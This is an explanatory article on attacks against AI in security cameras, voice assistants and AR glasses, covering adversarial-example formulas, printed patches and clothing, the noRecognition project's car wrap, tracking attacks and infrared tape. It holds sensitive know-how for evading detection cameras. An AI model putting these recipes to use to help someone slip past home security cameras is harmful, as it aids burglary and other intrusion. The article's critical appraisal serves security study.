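# Attacks on AI in security cameras, voice assistants and augmented reality, and keeping these devices safe in use

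## How these devices turn light and sound into decisions

Embedded AI is an AI model that runs in a device such as a camera, speaker or pair of glasses, often with help from a cloud service. A home security camera uses one to tell a person from a cat or a swaying branch, and a smart speaker uses one to recognise its wake word, the name that starts a request. Augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which draw digital content over the wearer's view, use several at once to track the head and make sense of the room. People rely on the results. A householder goes back to sleep because no alert came, and a spoken request can unlock a front door.

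These models make mistakes on their own, and people can also cause mistakes deliberately with a printed pattern on a shirt, light, radio waves, sound or a stolen password. What an attack requires and achieves depends largely on which step it targets in the processing between the outside world and the device's response.

### From lens to alert

In a camera, light passes through the lens to an image sensor, which turns it into a noisy electrical signal. An image signal processor then turns that signal into a picture. *ISPCloak* (2026) lists the steps: correcting the black level, setting the white balance, filling in the colours missing at each pixel, converting between colour systems and adjusting the brightness curve.

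Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that these steps can destroy, strengthen or even create an attacker's pattern. Earlier work on attacks had mostly assumed that the steps leave the pattern intact. They designed image changes that fooled a classifier 92% of the time when its images came from one particular image processor, while aiming to leave the same classifier unaffected when the images came from others. A result from one camera may therefore not hold for another brand, even if both run the same AI model.

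The finished picture goes to a detection model, a neural network that marks objects and gives each a score between 0 and 1. On a cheap camera, this model has to be compressed. *Cost-Efficient, High-Quality AI for Consumer-Grade Smart Home Cameras* (Chen, 2024) describes how the camera maker Wyze combines its own footage, its own models and compression to get a small, fast person detector.

A detection triggers an alert or action only when its score exceeds a set level, called the confidence threshold. *Filters*, a documentation page for the open-source home camera recorder Frigate, gives an example in which the software counts any single-frame score below 0.6 as zero, takes the median of the recent scores, and reports a person only when that median reaches 0.85. Scores of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.85 in three successive frames produce no detection, because the 0.55 counts as zero and the median is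 then 0.7. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people who are far away or half hidden.

The threshold also means that an intruder only has to keep the model's score slightly too low, not make the model mistake them for something else. SC Media reported that when researchers at the security company HiddenLayer tried to get past a Wyze camera, the score was too low to alert the owner to an intruder, although the camera recognised the dog. The researchers considered their work too impractical to threaten owners.

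What happens after a detection depends on the system. In Wyze's monitoring service, according to Chen, a human checks the video and either dismisses the event or triggers the alarm. Larger surveillance systems follow each person from frame to frame, match identities and sometimes add thermal cameras. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) therefore argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that hiding from a detector in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity a moment later.

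Even cameras of the same brand can divide processing between the device and the cloud differently. Newer Nest cameras detect people, animals and vehicles on the device, while older ones stream video to company servers for the more advanced detection, according to Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion*. A second, larger model may then describe the recorded event. In an example from Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a "Person seen" notification later becomes "Person rides bike outside". According to Automated Home, this step sends event information through Google's cloud.

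### From microphone to action

*DolphinAtack* (2017) divides a voice assistant into three main parts: voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. The microphone turns sound into a voltage, which circuits amplify, filter and digitise. The device then waits for its wake word.

Voice assistants listen for their wake word constantly, so the detector has to use little power and computing time. On iPhones, a small low-power processor runs the first detector while the main processor sleeps, according to Apple's *Hey Siri*. In early versions, that detector was a network with five layers of 32 units. A score above a threshold woke the main processor, which ran a larger network with five layers of 192 units on the same sound, according to an Apple passage quoted in iMore's *How 'Hey Siri' Works*. Apple has also described later stages that check whether the enrolled user spoke and whether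 the whole utterance was meant for Siri. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental activations, found that the Amazon Echo's model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB and used about half the time of a 1 GHz processor.

The device sends audio to a server only after it detects the wake word. A much stronger speech recogniser on the server often checks for the wake word again and discards the recording if the word is absent. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021) reports that this check greatly reduced false alarms in Google's Assistant and only slightly increased missed activations. The system then turns the speech into text and the text into a command. Newer assistants pass the text, or the sound itself, to a large language model, which writes an answer or chooses an action such as playing music, sending a message or operating a lock.

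Many cameras and speakers use a small model on the device to decide which events to send to a larger, stronger model. An attacker who wants to trigger a false action has to pass every check, but one who wants to go unnoticed has to defeat only the small model, because the larger one never receives an event that the small one doesn't pass on.

### From cameras and motion sensors to an overlay

AR glasses work continuously rather than issuing single alerts. Outward-facing cameras take pictures, while accelerometers and gyroscopes measure movement many times a second. Tracking software picks out distinctive points in the pictures, follows them from frame to frame, and combines their apparent motion with the sensor readings to estimate the head's position and direction. The motion sensors are fast, but their errors accumulate, so the software uses the camera pictures to correct them.

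Other models find floors, walls, tables and hands, estimate distances and recognise objects or text. A final stage draws each label or virtual object so that it appears fixed in the room. Tracking errors put content in the wrong place, and recognition errors attach the wrong content to real things. Tracking has to run on the glasses or on a nearby phone or computer, because even a short delay makes the overlay slide as the head turns. Questions such as "what is this building?" can go to the cloud. Some smart glasses have no overlay and combine a camera with a voice assistant, so they have the weaknesses of both.

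### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Let *x* be the original input, for instance a picture as a list of pixel values, *y* the correct answer and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and training makes it small. The attacker adds a change *d* and looks for the one that makes the loss as large as possible within a limit ε:

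$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+d),\, y\big)$$

The condition under "max" means no single value in the picture may change by more than ε. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on very small AI chips, uses a common setting of 8/255. Each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may then change by at most eight steps, which a person hardly notices.

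To find *d*, the attacker turns training around. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, the direction that makes the error worse. The simplest method moves all values by the full ε in that direction at once:

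$$d = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the change back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels holds 27,648 values, and the attack pushes every one of them in a harmful direction. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer *t* minimises the loss for *t* instead, and an attacker targeting a person detector can lower the score for "person".

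All this assumes that the attacker can edit the digital image. A physical attack is made in the world the sensor observes, so the change has to survive distance, lighting, the lens and the image processor before it reaches the model. Physical attackers therefore often use visible changes. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to change a model's output when a camera captures it. The attacker can alter the pixels within the patch by any amount, but the patch covers only a limited area.

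### What the attacker knows

Only someone who has the model can compute the gradient. White-box attacks use access to the model's internals, black-box attacks are made without it, and grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justifies studying them as a test against the worst case. The owner of an ordinary retail camera starts with black-box access, meaning they can put things in front of the camera and see whether an alert comes.

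Black-box attackers, who cannot compute the target model's gradient, can design the altered input on a model they control and then try it on the target. An attack transfers if it works on a different model from the one it was designed on. This can happen because models trained for similar tasks tend to have similar boundaries between their categories.

How well the attack works depends on the task. Huckelberry and colleagues trained a substitute on a target model's answers and used it to compute altered pictures. These pictures cut the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% on a task with ten classes. On a different target that only detected whether a person was present, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 73.4%. The team's likely explanation is that a model with two classes has only one boundary, so a change has to push the picture further and can't move it into another neighbouring class by chance.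 The person-detection figure is the relevant one for a doorbell, but it probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the team fed the pictures in electronically and neither a lens nor bad light affected them.

### Small chips, coarse numbers and long service lives

The AI chips in many cameras can handle only whole numbers. Axis, which makes network cameras, tells developers in *Quantization* to convert a model's weights from decimals to integers, a step called quantisation. An eight-bit weight can take only 256 values. In *General suggestions*, Axis advises developers not to expect the latest designs to run on a camera and recommends older standard ones such as ResNet and MobileNet. Attackers can read this advice too and use it to narrow down which public models to practise on.

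Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, once seemed to be a defence because it makes the model's response change in steps instead of smoothly. The gradient is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, so the usual method of calculating an attack fails. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) tested this protection with a mild pixel-level attack. A full-precision model kept 8% accuracy, a model quantised after training kept 16%, and a model trained with quantisation in mind kept 59%.

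Patches were harder to stop. In one test on small photographs, a patch computed at full precision succeeded 86% of the time against the original network and 84% against its 8-bit version. Another patch on another network dropped from 96% to 42%. Low precision therefore sometimes weakens a patch, but not reliably. Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing TinyML Security*, attacked a handwritten-digit classifier on a workstation and then on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. At the same attack strength, the error rate was 67.9% on both. The task was simple and the alterations were heavy, but the result gives no sign that moving a model to a cheap board makes it safer.

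Small processors also have little capacity to run extra checks alongside the main model. Cameras and speakers can stay in use for many years, and Huckelberry and colleagues point out that software updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems. A model that is never updated will face attacks invented after it left the factory. The cloud part is easier to keep up to date because the company can replace it for every customer at once.

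### Where attacks enter, and who can make them

An attacker can interfere at four points:

- The scene or sound: a patterned shirt, a spoken command from a television, or a sign whose words an assistant follows as instructions.
- The sensor: a signal that the hardware turns into false data. Long, in *Introduction to IoT & Embedded Security*, a university lecture, gives the example of laser light that a microphone registers as sound.
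- The model: copying it, altering its weights or corrupting the data it learns from.
- The device's software: its operating system, apps, passwords and cloud account.

Researchers classify these attacks differently. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) reserves "adversarial attack" for digital changes and classes physical manipulation as sensor spoofing, whereas *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) uses the term for both. NIST leaves attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The distinction matters less to a camera's owner, since a burglar gets the same result by switching the camera off through a stolen account as by fooling its detector.

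Few attackers can reach all four points.

| Attacker | Usual aim | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar | Enter without an alert | The scene, the outside of the camera, perhaps its radio link |
| Person avoiding surveillance | Escape detection or tracking | Their own clothing and appearance |
| Prankster | Set off a speaker or a false alarm | Sound and light from nearby, or an online video |
| Abusive partner | Watch, control or frighten someone at home | The device itself, the shared account, often an enrolled voice |
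| Criminal group | Gain control of many devices for profit | Software over the internet, and purchased devices to study |
| Malicious app maker | Take data or show false content | Software on the device, within the permissions users grant |

Attackers do not need technical skill to be dangerous here. An abusive partner who knows the password does not need an adversarial example. Criminal groups have also mostly used simple methods. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices that flooded websites with traffic, exploited weak passwords to infect more than 600,000 cameras, printers, routers and other machines, by the figure Long cites.

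A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a claim of security means little without one. In Huckelberry and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the device in hand for a while, can feed pictures into the connection between sensor and chip, and can observe only outward signs, such as a pin that switches on at a detection. The attacker knows that the model uses 8-bit numbers and has a stock of similar pictures, but knows nothing of the model's design or weights. Querying the person detector in this way took between half an hour and 2.2 hours, depending on the chip. A stranger could hardly do that on someone's porch, but could buy the same mass-produced doorbell and work on it at home. A fully secure device would resist every attack the threat model allows, including attacks by people who have studied the defence.

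Some people who defeat cameras would not call themselves attackers. They never agreed to be recorded, and they wear a patterned coat or cover their face to protect their privacy. The camera's software cannot tell them from burglars, so a maker who hardens a detector against burglars also hardens it against people protecting their privacy.

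## Printed patterns that hide people and cars from camera software

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that, when it works, keeps a detection model's score for a person or car below the threshold for detection. The wearer still appears in the recording, usually in conspicuous clothes. Researchers have put these patches on card, T-shirts and sweaters since 2019. In August 2026, one of these researchers sent a patterned Toyota past a licence-plate camera of a make that many US police departments use.

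The success rates in this research are often high, but most are measured per picture. A camera takes many pictures of someone walking up a garden path, so a pattern with a high success rate may still fail to hide the person in some of them.

### Computing a pattern that survives movement

A patterned shirt has to work in thousands of pictures that nobody has taken yet, from different angles and in different light. The usual solution is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). The attacker looks for the pattern that gives the best average result over many random variations of the scene. For a pattern *p* meant to hide people, the calculation is:

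$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\max_i\, s_i\big(A(x,p,t)\big)\Big] + \alpha\, TV(p) + \beta\, NPS(p)$$

Here *x* is a photograph of a person, and *t* is a random draw of viewing conditions, such as angle, distance, brightness, blur and the way the cloth folds. The function *A* distorts the pattern according to *t* and pastes it onto the person. The detector then proposes many overlapping boxes, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its "person" score for box *i*. The formula uses the highest score because one high-scoring box is enough for the detector to find the person. 𝔼 is the average over photographs and conditions, which the attacker estimates from random samples.

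The other two terms keep the pattern usable outside the computer:

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j})^2 + (p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1})^2}$$

$$NPS(p) = \sum_{i,j} \min_{c \in C} |p_{i,j} - c|$$

*TV*, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A low value means smooth areas of colour, which survive lens blur and bleeding dye better than fine speckle. *NPS*, the non-printability score, measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour in *C*, the set of colours the printer can produce. The weights α and β set how much hiding power the attacker gives up for smoothness and printable colours.

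Suppose a detector reports a person only when its score reaches 0.6. One pattern lowers the score to 0.05 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.90 from three other angles, for an average of 0.69. A second pattern lowers the score to 0.40 from all four angles. The second has the lower average and hides the wearer from every angle, while the first works from only one. But the pattern with the lowest average isn't always the best. Scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90 average 0.30, which is lower than 0.40, although the wearer is visible from the fourth angle. A camera will probably see someone walking past from that angle at some point.

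The method also prepares the pattern only for the variations the attacker simulated. If the simulation leaves out video compression or the camera's image processor, the pattern may perform differently on a real camera than it did in the simulation.

### From a square of card to a sweater

*Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), by Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium, applied patches to person detection. The patch, a square that a person holds in front of the body, targeted YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors. In digital tests, the detector still found 87% of people when the square contained random noise, so covering part of the body with a busy pattern had little effect by itself. When the square contained the computed pattern, the detector found only 26%. The team showed the printed patch on film but did not measure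 its effect systematically.

The paper was one of several warnings at the time. Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* described work at SwRI, a US research institute, on how little of a pattern must be visible to a camera for the software to miss an object or get its location wrong. This matters for clothing because an arm or a bag often covers part of a shirt.

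Cloth stretches and creases, unlike card, so a team from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people wearing it. The squares showed how the fabric distorted in each frame, and the team applied the same distortions to its trial patterns while computing them. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*, the first version of the paper claimed success rates against the YOLOv2 detector of up to 79% in digital tests and 63% with a real shirt. The version published in 2020 reports 74% and 57%, compared with 18% for the best earlier physical attack on a person detector. Modelling the folds evidently helped a great deal, though the detector still found the wearer of the real shirt in roughly four frames out of ten.

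A University of Maryland group put its pattern on a sweater and tested it against a YOLO detector. According to Hackaday's *Render Yourself Invisible to AI with This Adversarial Sweater of Doom* (2022), the group wanted to probe the weaknesses of detectors, not to make a practical invisibility cloak.

### Newer detectors, distance and live tests

Detectors have changed several times since YOLOv2, and patterns made for older detectors do not necessarily work against newer ones. Huang, Ren and colleagues tested this in *AdvReal* (2025), which computes clothing patterns on flat images and three-dimensional models of the body at the same time. In physical tests against YOLOv12, a much later detector of the same family, their clothing succeeded about 70% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for two earlier methods. At four metres, their clothing succeeded more than 90% of the time,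 both from the front and at an oblique angle.

Four metres is a realistic distance for a doorbell camera but not for one on a tall pole. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an article about the project behind the patterned Toyota, warns that a pattern loses its fine detail when the wearer is 50 metres from an ordinary high-definition camera. By simple geometry, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip 100 metres wide at that distance. The image is 1,920 pixels wide, so a shirt half a metre wide takes up about ten of them. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across before analysing it, the shirt is only about three pixels wide, too few to show anything but the broadest blocks of colour. The person is then only about 11 pixels tall, and the detector may well miss them even in a plain shirt.

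Designers use large shapes and repeating tiles. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) explains that a tiled pattern survives when the fabric is cut and shows the same design whichever part of the garment the camera sees. The size of the tile still matters, so a pattern that works at one distance from the camera may fail at another.

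Laboratory results on face recognition are open to similar doubts. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested physical disguises in real life and compared the results with earlier computing research. They concluded that digital alterations work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition, in which a system must find and match a moving face in a public place.

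### The noRecognition project

The most prominent recent attempt to move these patterns from simulation to real-world use is noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City. He began it after feeling uneasy about cameras identifying people at a protest. *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he was testing patterns against ten models, mostly in simulation, and hoped to try them on real cameras soon. By August he had run 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East, and was using eleven models.

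The software proposes a pattern, puts it on a picture of a person and checks whether the detector still finds them. If it does, the software changes the pattern and tries again. TechSpot describes this as reinforcement learning, in which a program uses the results of its trials to learn which designs to try next. In *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, a preview of Swearingen's conference talk, Price calls it a genetic algorithm, which makes new patterns from the most successful ones. hamradio.my reports that the project includes both methods and also computes patterns from gradients, using terms for detection score, smoothness and printable colour like those in the formula above. The 31.7 million tests therefore show how extensively Swearingen searched, but little about how well the best pattern works.

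Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but was still looking for "one pattern that works across many models at once". Some pattern exists for each model he tested, but a person can wear only a few at a time. Press reports can easily give the impression that one shirt defeats all eleven algorithms. TechSpot wrote that the software had produced patterns that can defeat all eleven, and *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that, according to Swearingen, it beats all of them.

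Of the eleven models, five detect people, four detect faces and two match a face to an identity, according to hamradio.my's list. A printed T-shirt leaves the face uncovered, so one that fools the person detectors may not fool the other six models. The project's clothing line therefore includes a tube of fabric that the wearer can pull up as a neck gaiter.

hamradio.my gives two success rates, both from simulation. Against a person detector taken from the firmware of deployed commercial cameras, patterns covering a whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 evaluations, or 61.7%. Against a standard YOLOv5 model the figure was 90%. The camera's own detector therefore still found the person in 92 of 240 cases, which is hard to square with "defeated" in the everyday sense. The article does not say whether the same pattern produced both figures. If it did, nearly a third of its success disappeared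 between a public model and a related one that a manufacturer had put into a product.

That difference also matters for another press claim, that the tests covered the software behind Flock's plate readers, Axon's body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI. Price says, more carefully, that Swearingen tests against the same model architectures that run inside such systems. Two detectors can share an architecture, meaning the arrangement of their layers, but have quite different weights because their makers trained them on different pictures. A pattern that fools the public version therefore may not fool the commercial one.

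The project does take more care over its controls than much of the earlier clothing research. A garment can defeat a detector simply by covering the body or face, whatever its maker prints on it. Each simulated pattern therefore competes with a solid black garment of exactly the same shape and area, and only the difference counts:

$$\text{gain from the pattern} = \text{non-detection with the pattern} - \text{non-detection in black}$$

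In hamradio.my's made-up example, black cloth hides the person in 10% of cases and the pattern does so in 65%, which would put the pattern's own effect at 55 percentage points. The article does not give the black garment's score in the 240 evaluations, so it is unclear how much of the 61.7% is due to the pattern. Black cloth is also a fairly weak control because it accounts for covering the body but not for bright, busy printing, which the Leuven team's square of random noise did control for.

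According to hamradio.my, the project also tests patterns on people whose pictures it did not use to design them, and reports results from the worst camera angle. Both practices make the reported rates more believable. But the project searched a very large number of patterns, so the best one will rank first partly by luck. If the 240 evaluations helped to choose that pattern, its true rate is probably lower than 61.7%, and measuring the difference would require testing the pattern on new people and scenes.

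Outsiders cannot easily check. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera makers cannot train their models on them. That is sensible for someone who wants the patterns to go on working, but it leaves buyers to rely on his word. They have been generous so far. His crowdfunding campaign asked for $5,000 and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

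### The Toyota and the Flock camera

For his first public test, at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock Safety camera. Besides reading number plates, Flock also offers a "Vehicle Fingerprint" that lets police search for cars by decals, bumper stickers and roof racks, according to a 2024 company presentation quoted in Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026). The wrap left the plate uncovered because hiding it is illegal. It was meant to stop the software from recognising a vehicle at all, so that none of the later steps would run.

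Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern works. Cluley reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, and that the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) is more cautious. It says that the camera "apparently" failed to classify the car and that this was a single test. None of these reports includes a response from Flock.

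Donut Media's film, which came out about three weeks later, shows how narrow the success was. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes the tests. With no wrap, the camera was more than 90% confident it was seeing a vehicle. Swearingen said it saves no photograph below 75%, so the pattern had to lower the score by at least about 15 points. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the wrap seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. Carscoops does not make clear whether the car at Def Con had its windows covered.

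A car with no visible windows looks less like a car, whatever the design on the vinyl. Driving the same Yaris past the same camera with plain vinyl over its bodywork and windows would test for this effect, much as the black garment did in the clothing tests, but Carscoops doesn't describe such a run. The film therefore shows that a heavily covered car can get past this camera, but not how much the computed pattern contributed. The method would also be impractical for drivers because it blocks the view to the side and makes the car unmistakable to everyone else on the road.

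Targeting only the number plate may be more practical. Carscoops also describes a clear sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan that leaves the plate readable to people but scrambles its characters for the software. The sticker would not prevent a search by colour, damage or roof rack, and drivers who use one risk breaking the law on obscured plates.

### Thirty frames on a garden path

Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 60% of frames, close to noRecognition's rate against the commercial camera detector. The wearer crosses the camera's view while the software analyses 30 frames, which takes six seconds at five frames a second. If every frame were an independent trial, the chance of staying hidden in all of them would be:

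$$0.6^{30} \approx 0.0000002$$

That is about 2 in 10 million. Even a pattern that works in 90% of frames would hide its wearer from detection throughout only 4% of the time. To give the wearer a 50% chance, it would have to work in 97.7% of frames.

Real frames are not independent, because a person looks much the same from one fifth of a second to the next. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the 30 frames amounted to only three different views, the chance of the pattern working for the whole walk would be 0.6³, or about 22%. In the extreme case, where the pattern either works for the whole walk or not at all, it would be 60%. The true figure lies between 2 in 10 million and 60%. To narrow it down, researchers would need more than a per-frame success rate. They would have to count how often the pattern works for a complete walk past a camera.

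The calculation also assumes that a single detection is enough to expose the wearer. To avoid false alarms, many systems require more than that. Under Frigate's median rule, for instance, a person whom the detector misses in more than half of the recent frames may never trigger an alert. The table shows how much the rule affects the result, again treating frames as independent.

| What it takes to raise an alert | Chance of passing 30 frames if the pattern hides 60% | If it hides 90% |
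|---|---|---|
| A detection in any one frame | 0.00002% | 4% |
| Three detections out of five, checked in six separate groups | 10% | 95% |
| Three detections in a row | 28% | 97% |

Correlation could also raise or lower these figures. A rule that reduces false alarms therefore also helps someone in a patterned shirt avoid triggering an alert. It is hard to limit false alarms and still catch that person, and people will unplug a device that bothers them too often. The maker can at least use different rules for different purposes. For example, a camera might save a clip after a single detection without alerting the owner, who can find it in the morning.

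### Attacks on tracking and identity

Larger systems use a multi-object tracker to connect detections over time. The tracker gives each person a number and predicts where they will be in the next frame. It then pairs its predictions with the best-fitting new boxes from the detector, judging by position and often by appearance. If a person has no matching box, the tracker keeps their record for a while in case they have only walked behind a tree. It can therefore keep following someone whose printed pattern hides them from the detector in only some frames.

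Using recorded driving scenes, Jia, Lu and colleagues found in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (2020) that an attack that only suppresses detections has to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect tracking, and no attack known then came near that rate.

They therefore attacked the prediction. For a few frames, their altered images made the detector draw the box a little to one side of the object, and the tracker updated its estimate of the object's speed and direction accordingly. Once the alteration stopped, the tracker predicted the wrong position and failed to match the object to its real one. This attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with an average of three altered frames, while suppressing detections for the same number of frames worked at most 25% of the time.

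For a home camera, a misplaced box could matter as much as a missing one. Many owners want alerts only from a zone such as the driveway, and a box that drifts out of the zone would not trigger an alert. But the attacker must control precisely where and when the box moves, which is much easier in a digital test than with a shirt on a moving person. Shifting the box is one of noRecognition's goals, according to hamradio.my, which gives no success rate for it.

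Another goal of the project is to make a face-recognition model match the wearer to a particular other person. If this worked, it would protect the wearer, but the system would place an uninvolved person at the scene. That is worse than a missed detection and harder to notice, because the system reports a confident match.

Bold patterns can also make people easier to identify. Systems that follow people from one camera to the next often compare clothing, and few garments are as distinctive as these. Fast Company Middle East reports that each piece in noRecognition's first clothing line will have a pattern generated for a single person. If that pattern fails to hide the wearer, software or a human searching the footage could use it to track them. Dela Cruz and colleagues' warning that a system may recover an identity a moment later is especially relevant here. Swearingen seems aware of the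 problem. He told Wilmore that he wants a scarf that a person in the next seat would not recognise as anti-surveillance clothing, though a subtler design gives the computation less contrast to work with.

A detector that uses more than visible light is even harder to fool. Ordinary printed cloth does not hide body heat from a thermal camera, and Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras use a vehicle's heat as well as its shape and wheels.

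### How far to trust the physical tests

Most of the evidence for patterned clothing comes from simulation or from a few people in front of a few cameras. *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, a 2020 review, objected to this on scientific and ethical grounds. It found that researchers did little physical testing, gave few details about participants and often added the tests as an afterthought. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) adds that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how they wore the garment. A shirt that works on a slim student in a corridor may crease differently on a larger person or someone in a wheelchair.

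The reviewers had a practical reason to worry, because activists had approached several of them about using such techniques in dangerous situations. A protester whose T-shirt failed to hide them from the camera software could be arrested.

Patches have tended to perform worse in more realistic tests. *REAP* (2023), a large benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, uses street photographs containing more than 14,000 traffic signs and matches each patch to the sign's angle and lighting, so that it looks as it would in the real scene. Patches did less harm than earlier research had suggested, and success in simpler simulations did not predict success in this one. Traffic signs are flat and rigid, which should make them easier to attack than cloth. A similar benchmark for clothing would need many wearers, several cameras and complete walks, with a plain garment and a random pattern for comparison.

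There is even less evidence that clothes sold to the public work. Quartz looked at shirts sold by online shops such as Redbubble and Teespring in *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*. The security expert Bruce Schneier suspects that most such clothing is security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. In Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he argues that there is no reason to trust the technology without serious testing. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, found the project's results promising but saw significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

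Some wearers may not mind if the patterns fail to hide them. In the article that Schneier quotes, a commentator named Bell agrees that nobody has properly tested these products but values them as a visible sign of resistance. A shirt can serve that purpose even when every camera recognises its wearer, as long as the wearer isn't also relying on it to hide them.

Even a pattern that passes a good test will not work forever. Between 2010 and 2013, the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up, to defeat the face detector that was then standard. The security industry abandoned that detector between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey now describes the original looks as no longer active. Camera makers can also train a model on known patterns, add a separate patch detector, or use defences with a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a certain size. Someone wearing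 an older pattern cannot tell that it has stopped working, because the camera looks the same whether or not its software has detected them.

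## Infrared, heat and signal interference against cameras

Printed patterns depend on colour, and many security cameras stop recording colour after dark. Some light the scene with infrared lamps, and others record the heat that people give off. To hide from these cameras, a person has to change how their body reflects infrared light or gives off heat, or interfere with the camera itself.

### How cameras see in the dark

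An ordinary camera sensor also responds to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red that people can see. By day, a filter blocks this light so that colours look natural. At night, the camera disables the filter and switches on LEDs that emit infrared light at about 850 nanometres.

Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, explain why a printed pattern fades under the near-infrared lamps used by night-time cameras. The sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally at 850 nanometres, so the picture turns grey. Differently dyed fabrics also reflect similar amounts of this light, so a colourful shirt looks plain and pale.

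Thermal cameras need no lamp. They record much longer infrared waves, which every warm surface emits:

$$M = \varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

*M* is the power emitted per unit of area, *T* the surface's absolute temperature, σ a constant, and ε the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the material emits heat. Dye barely changes *T* or ε, so a printed pattern hardly shows up on a thermal camera. Insulation or a heater changes *T*. If one patch of a coat is at 25 °C and the fabric around it is at 30 °C, the patch emits about 6% less than the fabric, enough to show up as a dark spot. Metal film has a low ε and mostly reflects heat from its surroundings, so it looks roughly as warm as the room.

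| Method | What changes | Where it enters | What the model reports | What a bystander notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective and dark tape | Reflected near-infrared light | The scene | No person | Tape on the clothes, which can be black |
| Insulation, metal film or heaters | Emitted heat | The scene | No person | Sometimes only an ordinary coat |
| Lamp or laser | Extra light on the pixels | The lens and sensor | Nothing behind the glare, or a wrong colour | Nothing, if the light is infrared |
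| Sound | Readings from the camera's motion sensor | The image stabiliser | Missed, false or wrong objects | Nothing, if the pitch is too high to hear |
| Radio waves | The electrical signal that carries the picture | The sensor or its cable | Missed, false or wrong objects | An antenna close to the camera |

### Tape under infrared lamps

Manufacturers usually mount the infrared LEDs around the lens to save space. Retro-reflective tape, the material on safety vests, sends light back towards its source and so into the lens, which makes the tape appear bright white on camera. Black insulating tape reflects little near-infrared light and appears dark. Retro-reflective tape can also look black to the human eye and work just as well.

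Niu and colleagues divided a computer model of the body into 31 parts and searched for the combination of bright and dark parts that most reduced the confidence of the YOLOv5 detector. The search needed only the detector's outputs. They then taped the pattern onto real clothes. It hid the wearer in 76% of cases at three metres, 91% at four and 96% at five, while clothes covered in reflective tape alone averaged 32%. Success was lowest at three metres partly because the bare head, hands and feet were easier to see. The team did not report rates beyond five metres, although many cameras watch people from further away.

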